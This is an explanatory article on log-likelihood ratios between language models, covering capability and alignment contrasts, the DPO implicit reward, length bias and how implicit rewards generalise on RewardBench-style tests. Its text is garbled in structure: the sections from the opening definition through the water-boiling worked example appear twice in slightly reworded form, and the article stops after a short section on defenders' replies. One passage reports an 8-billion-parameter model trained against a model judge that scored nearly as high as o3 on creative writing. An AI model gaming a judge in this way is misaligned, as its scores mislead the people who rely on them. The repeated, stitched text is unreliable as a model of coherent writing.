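# Capability contrast and alignment contrast in language-model log-likelihood ratios

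## What a log-likelihood ratio between two language models measures

The log-likelihood ratio between two language models is the log-probability that one of them gives to a text minus the log-probability that the other gives to the same text. Researchers use this ratio to steer a model while it writes and to decide which of two finished answers is better. The meaning of a high ratio depends on how the two models differ. A large model and a small one differ mostly in knowledge and skill. A model tuned to answer requests differs from its untuned version in whatever it learned from the tuning. Many pairs differ in both respects, and their ratios are the hardest to interpret.

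### From token probabilities to a ratio

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it, and this is how Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, set the matter out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

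log p(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and a text with a log-probability of −30 is likelier than one with −40. The log-likelihood ratio is the text's log-probability under one model, called the numerator model, minus its log-probability under the other, called the denominator model. When both models split the text into the same tokens, the ratio is also the sum of the differences at each token, so one can see which words produced the score.

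With natural logarithms, a log-likelihood ratio of 10 means that the numerator model gives the text about 22,000 times the probability that the denominator model does. A ratio of zero means that both models give the text the same probability, whether that probability is high or low.

### Where the models come from

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text, which yields a base model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues note in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) that a base model typically needs careful prompting to perform a task, and that tuning typically removes this need.

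Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers, so the model learns to produce text like them. Preference tuning adds comparisons between better and worse answers, which SFT data lack. Each prompt comes with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, labelled by human annotators or another model. Some developers train a separate reward model on these pairs and then optimise the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs.

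A model tuned only to fit preference labels can drift far from sensible text. To limit this drift, the training objective in preference tuning penalises distance from a reference model, which is typically a frozen copy of the SFT model from which tuning starts.

The ratio of tuned to base model measures something slightly different in each of the three model families Mitchell and colleagues used, because the tuned models were trained differently. Vicuna is Llama 1 with further supervised training on conversations between users and ChatGPT. The Falcon chat models also had supervised training on shared dialogues, while Llama-2-chat had both supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

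### Choosing tokens and ranking answers

To steer generation, a decoding method can compute the difference between two models' log-probabilities for every candidate token at each step and favour the tokens where it is large. Contrastive decoding does this with a large and a small model, on the view that the difference tracks the quality of text. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the difference in logits between a small tuned model and its untuned version, and adds it to the logits of a much larger base model. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. At any one step, a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by the same constant for every token, so using log-probabilities would give the same result.

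Steering token by token is not quite the same as choosing the best whole answer. Sampling exactly from a distribution reweighted by a ratio would require normalising over every possible answer, which is intractable. Mitchell and colleagues instead normalise at each step, which they describe as an approximation.

To rank answers, the two contrasted models don't need to generate any text. Both score the same finished answers, and the answer with the higher ratio is labelled "better". *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluates DPO models this way, treating a tuned model's ratio to its own reference as an implicit reward. That reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt.

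The labels can then be used to train another model. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, sampled 32 answers to each prompt, took the one with the highest ratio as the preferred answer, picked the dispreferred answer at random from the rest, and tuned a model on the resulting pairs. The two uses can also be combined. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes steering with the ratio between a small model after alignment and the same model before it, then training a stronger model on the output.

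### A grid of four models

Four models are enough to lay out the main comparisons.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | small base | small tuned |
| **Large** | large base | large tuned |

A capability contrast compares models that differ in size but not in tuning. The usual case is large base over small base, where the large model is called the expert and the small one the amateur. Large tuned over small tuned also qualifies if both models had the same kind of tuning. An alignment contrast compares models of the same size that differ in tuning, for example large tuned over large base. The name is a convention and does not imply that the tuning reflected human preferences well. A mixed contrast varies both size and tuning, as in large tuned over small base.

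The diagonal breaks into two steps:

log(large tuned / small base) = log(large tuned / large base) + log(large base / small base)

This holds for every text and for any models whatever, because the large base model enters once with a minus and once with a plus and cancels. There is another route, through the small tuned model:

log(large tuned / small base) = log(large tuned / small tuned) + log(small tuned / small base)

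Both routes through the grid give the same total, but the individual steps can differ. Tuning may shift a large model differently from a small one, and then the two alignment contrasts differ in size, as do the two capability contrasts. Some methods depend on the two contrasts of each kind being roughly equal, which is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues, for example, add the small model's tuning shift to the large base model to approximate the effect of tuning the large model. They point out that the same three terms can also be grouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small base models.

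On general instruction-following, their substitution closed 91% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its tuned version, and 88% of the gap for the 70-billion model, on average over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. But it did not help with code. A 7-billion model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of the problems on one coding test when allowed ten attempts at each, and adding the difference between the 13-billion and 7-billion base models lowered this to 65.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that generic pre-training at larger scale does not help once a model has been tuned for a particular domain. So the steps on opposite sides of the grid are only sometimes interchangeable.

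Mitchell and colleagues illustrate what each step can contribute with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model answered with a place, but the wrong city. The small base model spread its probability over his year of birth and two candidate cities, so the ratio between these two models favoured places over dates. The large base model was factually accurate but did not keep to the question, and reweighting its probabilities by the small pair's ratio produced the correct city. In their wider experiments, judged by GPT-4, enlarging the pre-trained part mostly improved factual accuracy and enlarging the tuned part mostly improved helpfulness. These are average tendencies and do not mean that every capability contrast measures only knowledge.

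### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model to turn the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees" into a question. Answer A states that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and that its boiling point falls with altitude. This is accurate but ignores the request. Answer B is "Does water boil at 100 degrees?", which is what the user asked for. The table gives invented log-probabilities for each answer under the four models, followed by the three contrasts.

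| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | −40 | −38 | B |
| Large base | −30 | −34 | A |
| Small tuned | −42 | −34 | B |
| Large tuned | −31 | −29 | B |
| Capability contrast (large base minus small base) | +10 | +4 | A |
| Alignment contrast (large tuned minus large base) | −1 | +5 | B |
| Mixed contrast (large tuned minus small base) | +9 | +9 | tie |

Moving from the small to the large base model makes both answers more probable, but A, the accurate statement, gains more, so the capability contrast favors A by six points. Tuning the large model makes A slightly less probable and B much more probable, so the alignment contrast favors B by six points. The two advantages cancel exactly in the mixed contrast. The route through the small tuned model necessarily gives the same totals (11 − 2 for A and 5 + 4 for B).

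The large tuned model on its own gives B the higher probability. The small base model does too, by the same two points, so subtracting removes the lead and produces a tie. A ratio can therefore rank options differently from its numerator model.

The exact tie is of course an artefact of the numbers I chose for convenience.

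## What a log-likelihood ratio between two language models measures

The log-likelihood ratio between two language models is the log-probability that one model assigns to a text minus the log-probability that the other assigns to the same text. Researchers use this ratio to steer a model while it writes and to decide which of two finished answers is better. The meaning of a high ratio depends on how the two models differ. A large model and a small one differ mostly in knowledge and skill. A model tuned to answer requests differs from its untuned version in whatever the tuning taught. Many pairs differ in both respects, and their ratios are the hardest to interpret.

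### From token probabilities to a ratio

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it, and this is how Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, set the matter out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

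log p(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

A log-probability is never above zero, and a text with a log-probability of −30 is likelier than one with −40. The log-likelihood ratio is the sum of the text's token log-probabilities under one model, called the numerator model, minus the sum under the other, called the denominator model. When both models split the text into the same tokens, the ratio is also the sum of the differences at each token, so one can see which words produced the score.

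With natural logarithms, a log-likelihood ratio of 10 means that the numerator model gives the text about 22,000 times the probability that the denominator model gives it. A log-likelihood ratio of zero means that both models give the text the same probability, which may be high or low.

### Where the models come from

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token on a very large and varied body of text. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, note that a model typically needs careful prompting to perform a task before tuning, but not after.

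Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, so the model learns to produce text like them. Preference tuning adds comparisons between better and worse answers, which the SFT data lack. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer, labelled by human annotators or another model. Some developers train a separate reward model on these pairs and then optimise the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the pairs directly.

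Preference tuning also needs a fixed reference model, typically a copy of the SFT model from which the tuning starts. The training objective penalises distance from this reference because optimising for the labels alone can lead the model to produce nonsensical text.

Models called "tuned" have been trained in quite different ways. Of the three families Mitchell and colleagues used, Vicuna was made by training Llama 1 on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The Falcon chat models also had supervised training on shared dialogues, while Llama-2-chat had both supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratio of tuned to base model therefore measures something slightly different in each family.

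### Choosing tokens and ranking answers

The difference between two models' log-probabilities can be used to steer generation, by computing it for every candidate token at each step and favouring the tokens where it is large. Contrastive decoding does this with a large and a small model, on the view that the difference tracks text quality. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, instead took the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version and added it to the scores of a much larger base model. They used logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Log-probabilities would give the same result, because at any one step they differ from logits by the same constant for every token.

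Steering token by token differs slightly from choosing the best whole answer. Sampling exactly from a distribution reweighted by a ratio requires normalising over every possible answer, which is intractable. Mitchell and colleagues instead normalise at each step, which they describe as an approximation.

Ranking answers requires no new text from the two contrasted models. Both score the same finished answers, and the answer with the higher ratio gets the label "better". *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluates DPO models this way, using the implicit reward, which is expressed by a tuned model's ratio to its own reference model. That reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt.

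Researchers can then train another model on the labels. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt, took the one with the highest ratio as the preferred answer, picked the dispreferred answer at random from the rest, and tuned a model on these pairs. Some methods combine steering with training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) generates answers by contrasting a small model after alignment with the same model before alignment, then trains a stronger model on those answers.

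### A grid of four models

Four models are enough to lay out the main comparisons.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | small base | small tuned |
| Large | large base | large tuned |

A capability contrast compares two models that differ in size. The usual case is large base over small base, where the large model is the expert and the small one the amateur. Large tuned over small tuned also counts, provided both had the same kind of tuning. An alignment contrast compares a tuned model with a base model of the same size, for example large tuned over large base. The name is a convention and does not imply that the tuning reflected human preferences well. A mixed contrast varies both size and tuning, as in large tuned over small base.

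The diagonal breaks into two steps:

log(large tuned / small base) = log(large tuned / large base) + log(large base / small base)

This holds for every text and for any models whatever, because the large base model enters once with a minus and once with a plus and cancels. There is another route, through the small tuned model:

log(large tuned / small base) = log(large tuned / small tuned) + log(small tuned / small base)

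The total is the same either way, but the individual steps can differ. Tuning may shift a large model differently from a small one, in which case the two alignment contrasts in the grid differ in size, and so do the two capability contrasts. Some methods depend on each pair being roughly equal, which is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues use the small model's tuning shift as a stand-in for the shift that tuning the large model would have produced. They point out that the same three terms can also be grouped as a small tuned model plus the difference between a large and a small base model.

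On general instruction-following, their substitution closed an average of 91% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its tuned version, and 88% of the gap for the 70-billion model, across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. But on one coding test, a 7-billion model specialised in Python scored 68.9% with ten attempts at each problem, and adding the difference between the 13-billion and 7-billion base models lowered the score to 65.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that generic pre-training at larger scale does not help once a model has been tuned for a particular domain. So the steps on opposite sides of the grid are sometimes, but not always, interchangeable.

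Mitchell and colleagues illustrate what each step can contribute with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model named a place, as the question required, but not the right city. The small base model spread its probability over his year of birth and two candidate cities, so the tuned-to-base ratio was higher for places than for dates. The large base model had the facts right but did not keep to the question. Reweighting its probabilities by the small models' ratio produced the correct city. In wider experiments judged by GPT-4, enlarging the pre-trained part mostly improved factual accuracy, and enlarging the tuned part mostly improved helpfulness. These are average tendencies and do not show that every capability contrast measures only knowledge.

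### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model to turn the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees" into a question. Answer A states that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at lower temperatures at higher altitudes, which is accurate but ignores the request. Answer B reads "Does water boil at 100 degrees?", as requested. The table gives invented log-probabilities for each answer under the four models, followed by the three contrasts.

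| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | −40 | −38 | B |
| Large base | −30 | −34 | A |
| Small tuned | −42 | −34 | B |
| Large tuned | −31 | −29 | B |
| Capability contrast (large base minus small base) | +10 | +4 | A |
| Alignment contrast (large tuned minus large base) | −1 | +5 | B |
| Mixed contrast (large tuned minus small base) | +9 | +9 | tie |

Moving from the small to the large base model makes both answers more probable, but A, the accurate statement, gains more, so it scores six points higher than B on the capability contrast. Tuning the large model makes A slightly less probable and B considerably more probable, so B scores six points higher on the alignment contrast. These two advantages cancel in the mixed contrast. Going through the small tuned model instead necessarily gives the same totals, 11 − 2 for A and 5 + 4 for B.

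The large tuned model and the small base model both give B the higher probability, by the same two points, so the subtraction removes B's lead and leaves a tie. A ratio's ranking can therefore differ from that of its numerator model.

A small change would break the tie. If the small base model had given A a log-probability of −41, A would have won on the mixed contrast, +10 to +9, with no change in the tuning. Someone who has only the two models on the diagonal can compute the total but cannot tell which gap produced it. With a third model from the grid, they can compute the two steps separately and weight them differently if they want.

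### Where SFT against base falls

A ratio between an SFT model and its base model lies along a row of the grid, so it counts as an alignment contrast here. But the gap contains no preference comparisons, since SFT uses only example answers. One can split the tuned column further and apply the same cancellation as before:

log(DPO / base) = log(DPO / SFT) + log(SFT / base)

Only the DPO-over-SFT term reflects training on pairs of better and worse answers.

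Xu and colleagues included an SFT-over-base pair, in which neither model had undergone preference tuning, to test whether a preference signal could come from what they call the overall capability improvement after SFT. But the two models have the same size and pre-training, and differ in that one was fine-tuned on answers that somebody considered worth imitating. Those answers may carry preferences indirectly. Vicuna, for instance, learned from the output of ChatGPT, which had itself been trained on human feedback. The pair therefore does not cleanly isolate a difference in capability.

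### Tokenizers and length

Using the ratio at the token level requires both models to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Otherwise their lists of next-token scores have different entries and can't be subtracted. Liu and colleagues require a common vocabulary but not a common model family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the requirement of a common vocabulary by converting each model's predictions to the level of single bytes, which all text shares. The paper applies the difference between a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model of one billion parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

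The condition is looser for ranking finished answers, because each model can split the text into tokens in its own way and still produce a total log-likelihood. However, the two models' scores can then no longer be compared token by token. Xu and colleagues still recommend using two models from the same family, arguing that unrelated models differ in ways that confuse the comparison.

Length is the more troublesome condition. If the numerator model gives each token, on average, a log-probability 0.1 higher than the denominator model does, the log-likelihood ratio is 10 for a 100-token answer and 20 for a 200-token answer, regardless of quality. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces the problem in DPO to this sum over tokens, which tends to make the reward margin too large when the chosen answer is much longer than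 the rejected one and too small when the chosen answer is sound but short.

Length can have a large effect on the ratio. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the tuned-over-reference ratio to label answers, and the preferred answers had an average string length 1,031 greater than the rejected ones. A length penalty changed the difference to −21. In *LaSeR* (2025), the ratio rose with length across 32 attempts at a single competition mathematics problem. A ratio that rises with length could favor wrong solutions, which tend to be longer than right ones on reasoning tasks, but one problem is weak evidence for a general rule.

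Explanations of the bias differ. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* attributes it mainly to human annotators who favour verbose answers, whereas the argument that it comes from summing over tokens would apply even if annotators had no preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports evidence from earlier work that complicates both explanations. The DPO ratio correlated only weakly with length on preference data like that used in training, but substantially on answers sampled from the tuned model. Summing over more tokens evidently does not produce the same bias on every set of answers.

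A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this per-token mean instead of standard DPO's sum. Dividing can change which answer scores higher. The mixed contrast in the invented example is a tie, but if answer A had 20 tokens and answer B had 10, A would score 0.45 per token and B would score 0.9. The additive identity still holds, because every term for a given answer is divided by the same number.

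### RewardBench and ArenaHard

RewardBench is one of two benchmarks that recur in the evidence on these ratios. It measures preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which a score ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Chance accuracy is 50%. The main sections are Chat (ordinary open-ended requests), ChatHard (trick questions and subtly wrong answers), Safety (refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones) and Reasoning (correct versus faulty mathematics and code).

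ArenaHard (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a model 500 difficult user prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's win rate, so ArenaHard evaluates a single model, whereas RewardBench can evaluate a log-likelihood ratio between two models.

People verified the preference labels in RewardBench, but many of the labels reflect correctness, such as working code over code with a bug. In the Chat section, 290 of the 358 pairs compare an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. A score that only separates strong models' writing from weak models' writing could do well on that section without tracking what people want when the answers are closer in quality.

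High accuracy also does not guarantee a useful training signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with results after reinforcement learning. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), lowers chance accuracy to 25% by using one chosen answer and three rejected ones. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

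ArenaHard is treated as a measure of human preference because its rankings agree with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between the two. But agreement across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to satisfy a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained against a model judge, that scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark's second version. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. Human readers would be unlikely to rate the two so closely. A similar model trained against a different judge scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on the hard prompts.

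## The view that only a tuned model and its own reference give a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, proves that if tuning against a reward fully succeeds, the log-likelihood ratio of the tuned model to its reference model equals that reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof does not cover the ratio of a large model to a small one, or of a tuned model to an unrelated model. On the strictest view, those ratios may be useful scores, but there are no grounds for calling them rewards.

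### From a reward to a ratio

Let r(x, y) be a number for how good answer y is as a response to prompt x. The developer wants a model whose answers earn a high reward on average, but which stays close to the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(model / reference) over answers sampled from the model. A positive constant β sets the price of moving away:

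maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(model, reference)

Both terms are averages over the same answers. One can therefore merge them and divide by −β, which turns the problem into a minimisation:

minimise: average of [log(model / reference) − r(x, y)/β]

Now take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever constant makes the results sum to one:

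optimum(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The constant Z(x) is the sum of reference × exp(r/β) over all possible answers to the prompt. The quantity to minimise is then KL(model, optimum) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is the optimum just defined.

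The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(optimum / reference) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it runs over every possible answer. But it is the same number for all answers to one prompt, so it drops out when one subtracts the reward of answer B from that of answer A:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [log-likelihood ratio of A − log-likelihood ratio of B]

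DPO needs only the difference in reward between two responses, because it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on r(A) − r(B). Rafailov and colleagues replaced this difference with the difference in log-likelihood ratios and fit the language model directly to the preference labels.

In an invented example with two possible answers, the reference model gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The reward r is 0 for A and 2 for B, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.8 for A and about 1.48 for B. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives the tuned model's probabilities, which are 35% for A and 65% for B. The log-likelihood ratio is −0.82 for A and 1.18 for B, a difference of 2, which equals the difference in reward.

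Two rewards that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt are equivalent, because they imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given reference and β, every group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(model / reference), so the conversion also preserves the preferences and the optimal model. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses this correspondence to treat the implicit reward like any other reward, even though it exists only after training.

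### What the derivation assumes

The log-likelihood ratio is defined only if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models normally do, but they give many absurd continuations tiny probabilities. For these continuations, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities can be large without meaning much.

The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum. Actual training uses a limited set of comparisons, stops after a pass or two through the data, and uses a network that may be unable to represent the optimum. The ratio still describes the trained model, but it may not match the reward behind the labels, and the derivation does not bound the error on answers unlike those in the training data.

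Finally, the denominator has to be the model in the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the answers in the preference data when it is available. In their dialogue experiment, an unknown language model had written the answers, so they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred answers alone and ran DPO from there. This substitute only approximates the model that wrote the data, but it is the correct denominator for the resulting model because tuning started from it.

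### A different denominator

Someone who wants to score answers may not have the reference model, or may have another that seems to work better. Replacing the reference changes the score in a simple way:

β log(tuned / other) = β log(tuned / reference) + β log(reference / other)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second compares two models that have had no preference tuning. Unlike Z(x), it varies from answer to answer, so it doesn't cancel when one compares A with B.

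In the example above, suppose that the other model gives A 20% and B 80%. The new ratio is 0.56 for A and −0.21 for B, so A now scores higher, although the reward favours B by two points and the tuned model hasn't changed. With a different denominator, the extra term could instead have widened B's lead, and the derivation gives no reason to expect either outcome. A weaker denominator sometimes works better in practice than the true reference, but a defender of the strict view can accept that result and still deny that the extra term is part of the reward that tuning optimised.

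This argument shows only that the second term has no guarantee, not that it is harmful. If log(reference / other) happened to track something people value, adding it would improve the ranking.

### When the reference is poor

The ratio measures how much tuning has changed an answer's probability, and that probability can rise a lot while remaining low. If the reward gap in the example is 1 instead of 2, the tuned model gives A about 60% and B about 40%. A is still more likely, although it is the worse answer, because its probability under the reference was so much higher. The ratio is higher for B, by exactly one point.

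Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a criticism of DPO on this case. They show that the optimal model prefers the better answer only if

log reference(better) − log reference(worse) > −(reward gap)/β

When the reference falls below this threshold, a model can reduce its DPO loss and still prefer the answer that people rejected. Yang and colleagues also argue that the training signal weakens as the model improves on the reference, so the model may keep preferring the rejected answer. They conclude that DPO optimises an advantage over the reference rather than agreement with human preference itself, and that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback only when the reference meets the threshold for every pair.

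The conclusion about equivalence seems too strong. The derivation never uses the assumption that the optimal model prefers the better answer, and by Yang and colleagues' formula, the optimum of reinforcement learning prefers the worse answer in the same cases. The warning matters for generating text, but for ranking finished answers it supports subtracting the reference, since ranking by the tuned model's probability alone would have put A first.

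### Reading any tuned model as an optimum

The derivation goes from a reward to a tuned model, but Mitchell and colleagues start with a tuned model and define the reward as the log-likelihood ratio between it and the base model from which its tuning began. The tuned model is then the exact optimum for that reward, with the base model as reference and β equal to 1. This is true however the tuning was done, and they apply it even to Vicuna and the Falcon chat models, which had only supervised training.

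The strict view therefore also covers an SFT model and its base, whose log-likelihood ratio gives an implicit reward for resembling the example answers. For a model tuned in several stages, such as Llama-2-chat, the log-likelihood ratio to the base model is the sum of the rewards from all the stages.

But extending the same reasoning creates a difficulty for the strict view. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out that under mild conditions the formula holds for any pair of models, so either can be read as the reward-tuned version of the other. They use it to find the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B into that of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Of the 85,517 tokens they scored for the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last,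 ahead of a formatting mark.

The ratio between Llama and Gemma describes a real difference between the two models, but the training that the formula describes never took place, since nobody made Llama by tuning Gemma on a reward for freedom. Every pair of models has a reward for which one model is the optimum, so the existence of such a reward does not distinguish a tuned model and its own reference from other pairs. Their history does, because training turned the reference into the tuned model and the ratio measures that change.

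Christian and colleagues also had trouble with minute probabilities, because the raw difference in log-probability gave high scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. To test this score, they tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority and checked how well various scores recovered those words. Theirs was the most sensitive. This small but direct test shows that a ratio can reveal what a model learned from tuning, at least for single words and with some correction for rare tokens.

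### What the ratio encodes

If the ratio reflects what the model learned in tuning, it reflects human preference only to the extent that the training data did. Many preference datasets contain no human judgements. In UltraFeedback, which several of the experiments below use, GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair, so a model tuned on it has an implicit reward for what GPT-4 prefers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that train the same kind of ratio on labels for whether a whole answer is correct, then read off its value at each step of the answer. That ratio is meant to measure correctness rather than human preference.

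Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give a more exact account. They treat tuning as an update on evidence. Let X be some property that depends only on the text and not on which model wrote it, such as being safe. Suppose that the tuned model is what one gets by starting with the reference and learning that X holds. By Bayes' rule,

tuned(y) is proportional to reference(y) × probability of X given y

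Dividing by reference(y) leaves the probability of X given y. The ratio therefore ranks texts by how likely they are to have X, the property that separates the tuned model from the reference. Won and colleagues prove that one can always construct a suitable X, so this is another way to read any update. X need not be a property that anyone has named or wanted.

They then give conditions under which a log-ratio is the right form of reward for learning from comparisons, without starting from the KL penalty. Suppose that the chosen answers come from the reference model and the rejected ones from a third model. Suppose also that the ratio of the reference's probabilities to the third model's is proportional to a fixed power of the ratio of the target model's probabilities to the reference's. Then the log-ratio of target to reference, plus a constant, is the only reward with which preference optimisation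 recovers the target.

In a synthetic test, DPO came closer to the target than four rival training objectives. But Won and colleagues placed the third model exactly as far behind the reference as the target was ahead of it, so the condition held by construction. The test therefore confirms the theorem without showing how often ordinary preference data satisfy the condition. Won and colleagues do report that preferences in real instruction-following datasets fit this account better than one in which labels follow the target model's own probabilities.

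### How the implicit reward does on new answers

None of this guarantees that an implicit reward will score unfamiliar answers accurately. The natural baseline is an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for each answer. One can train both on the same comparisons.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models, using three instruction-tuned models of two to seven billion parameters and three preference datasets. Each reward was tested on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two kinds of reward were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit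 reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

| Model and training data | Implicit, familiar data | Explicit, familiar data | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

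The table gives preference accuracy in percent for four of the nine combinations. HH-RLHF is a set of human judgements on conversations with an assistant. The second row is perhaps the most informative, because the implicit reward was clearly better on familiar data but fell behind on other data.

A few points of difference in a reward's accuracy can matter when the reward labels data for further training. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B with DPO and then ran two more rounds, in which a reward chose the best and worst of eight new answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after the initial DPO, 11.1% after two rounds with the implicit reward, and 13.9% after two rounds with the explicit reward.

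*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. An explicit reward model scores an answer using the network's internal representation of it, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. If training makes an answer more likely to open with "Absolutely", some other openings must become less likely, possibly including "Certainly". Likewise, making a rejected word less likely can make its synonyms more likely.

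Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance. Training had therefore taught the implicit rewards nearly the reverse of the intended preference for any wording they had not seen.

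The task was artificial, with only eight answers, and the effect is much smaller on ordinary data. Across six models trained on UltraFeedback, average accuracy on paraphrased or translated answers was 60.2% for implicit rewards and 66.5% for explicit ones. On unaltered test answers, the averages were 64.6% and 75.2%, respectively. This gap of more than ten points is hard to reconcile with the near-parity that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. The two papers used different models and training runs, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

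*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, gives similar but less clean evidence. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averaged 55.4, while an explicit reward model from the Skywork series, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 64.7. The comparison is not controlled, because the two models differ in more than the form of the reward.

### What defenders can reply

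Rafailov and colleagues raised the question of generalisation in 2023 and reported some early evidence. They had models tuned to summarise Reddit posts summarise news articles instead. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for a model tuned by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward. However, this only tests what the tuned model writes, and a model can write well while its log-likelihood ratio ranks other models' answers badly.

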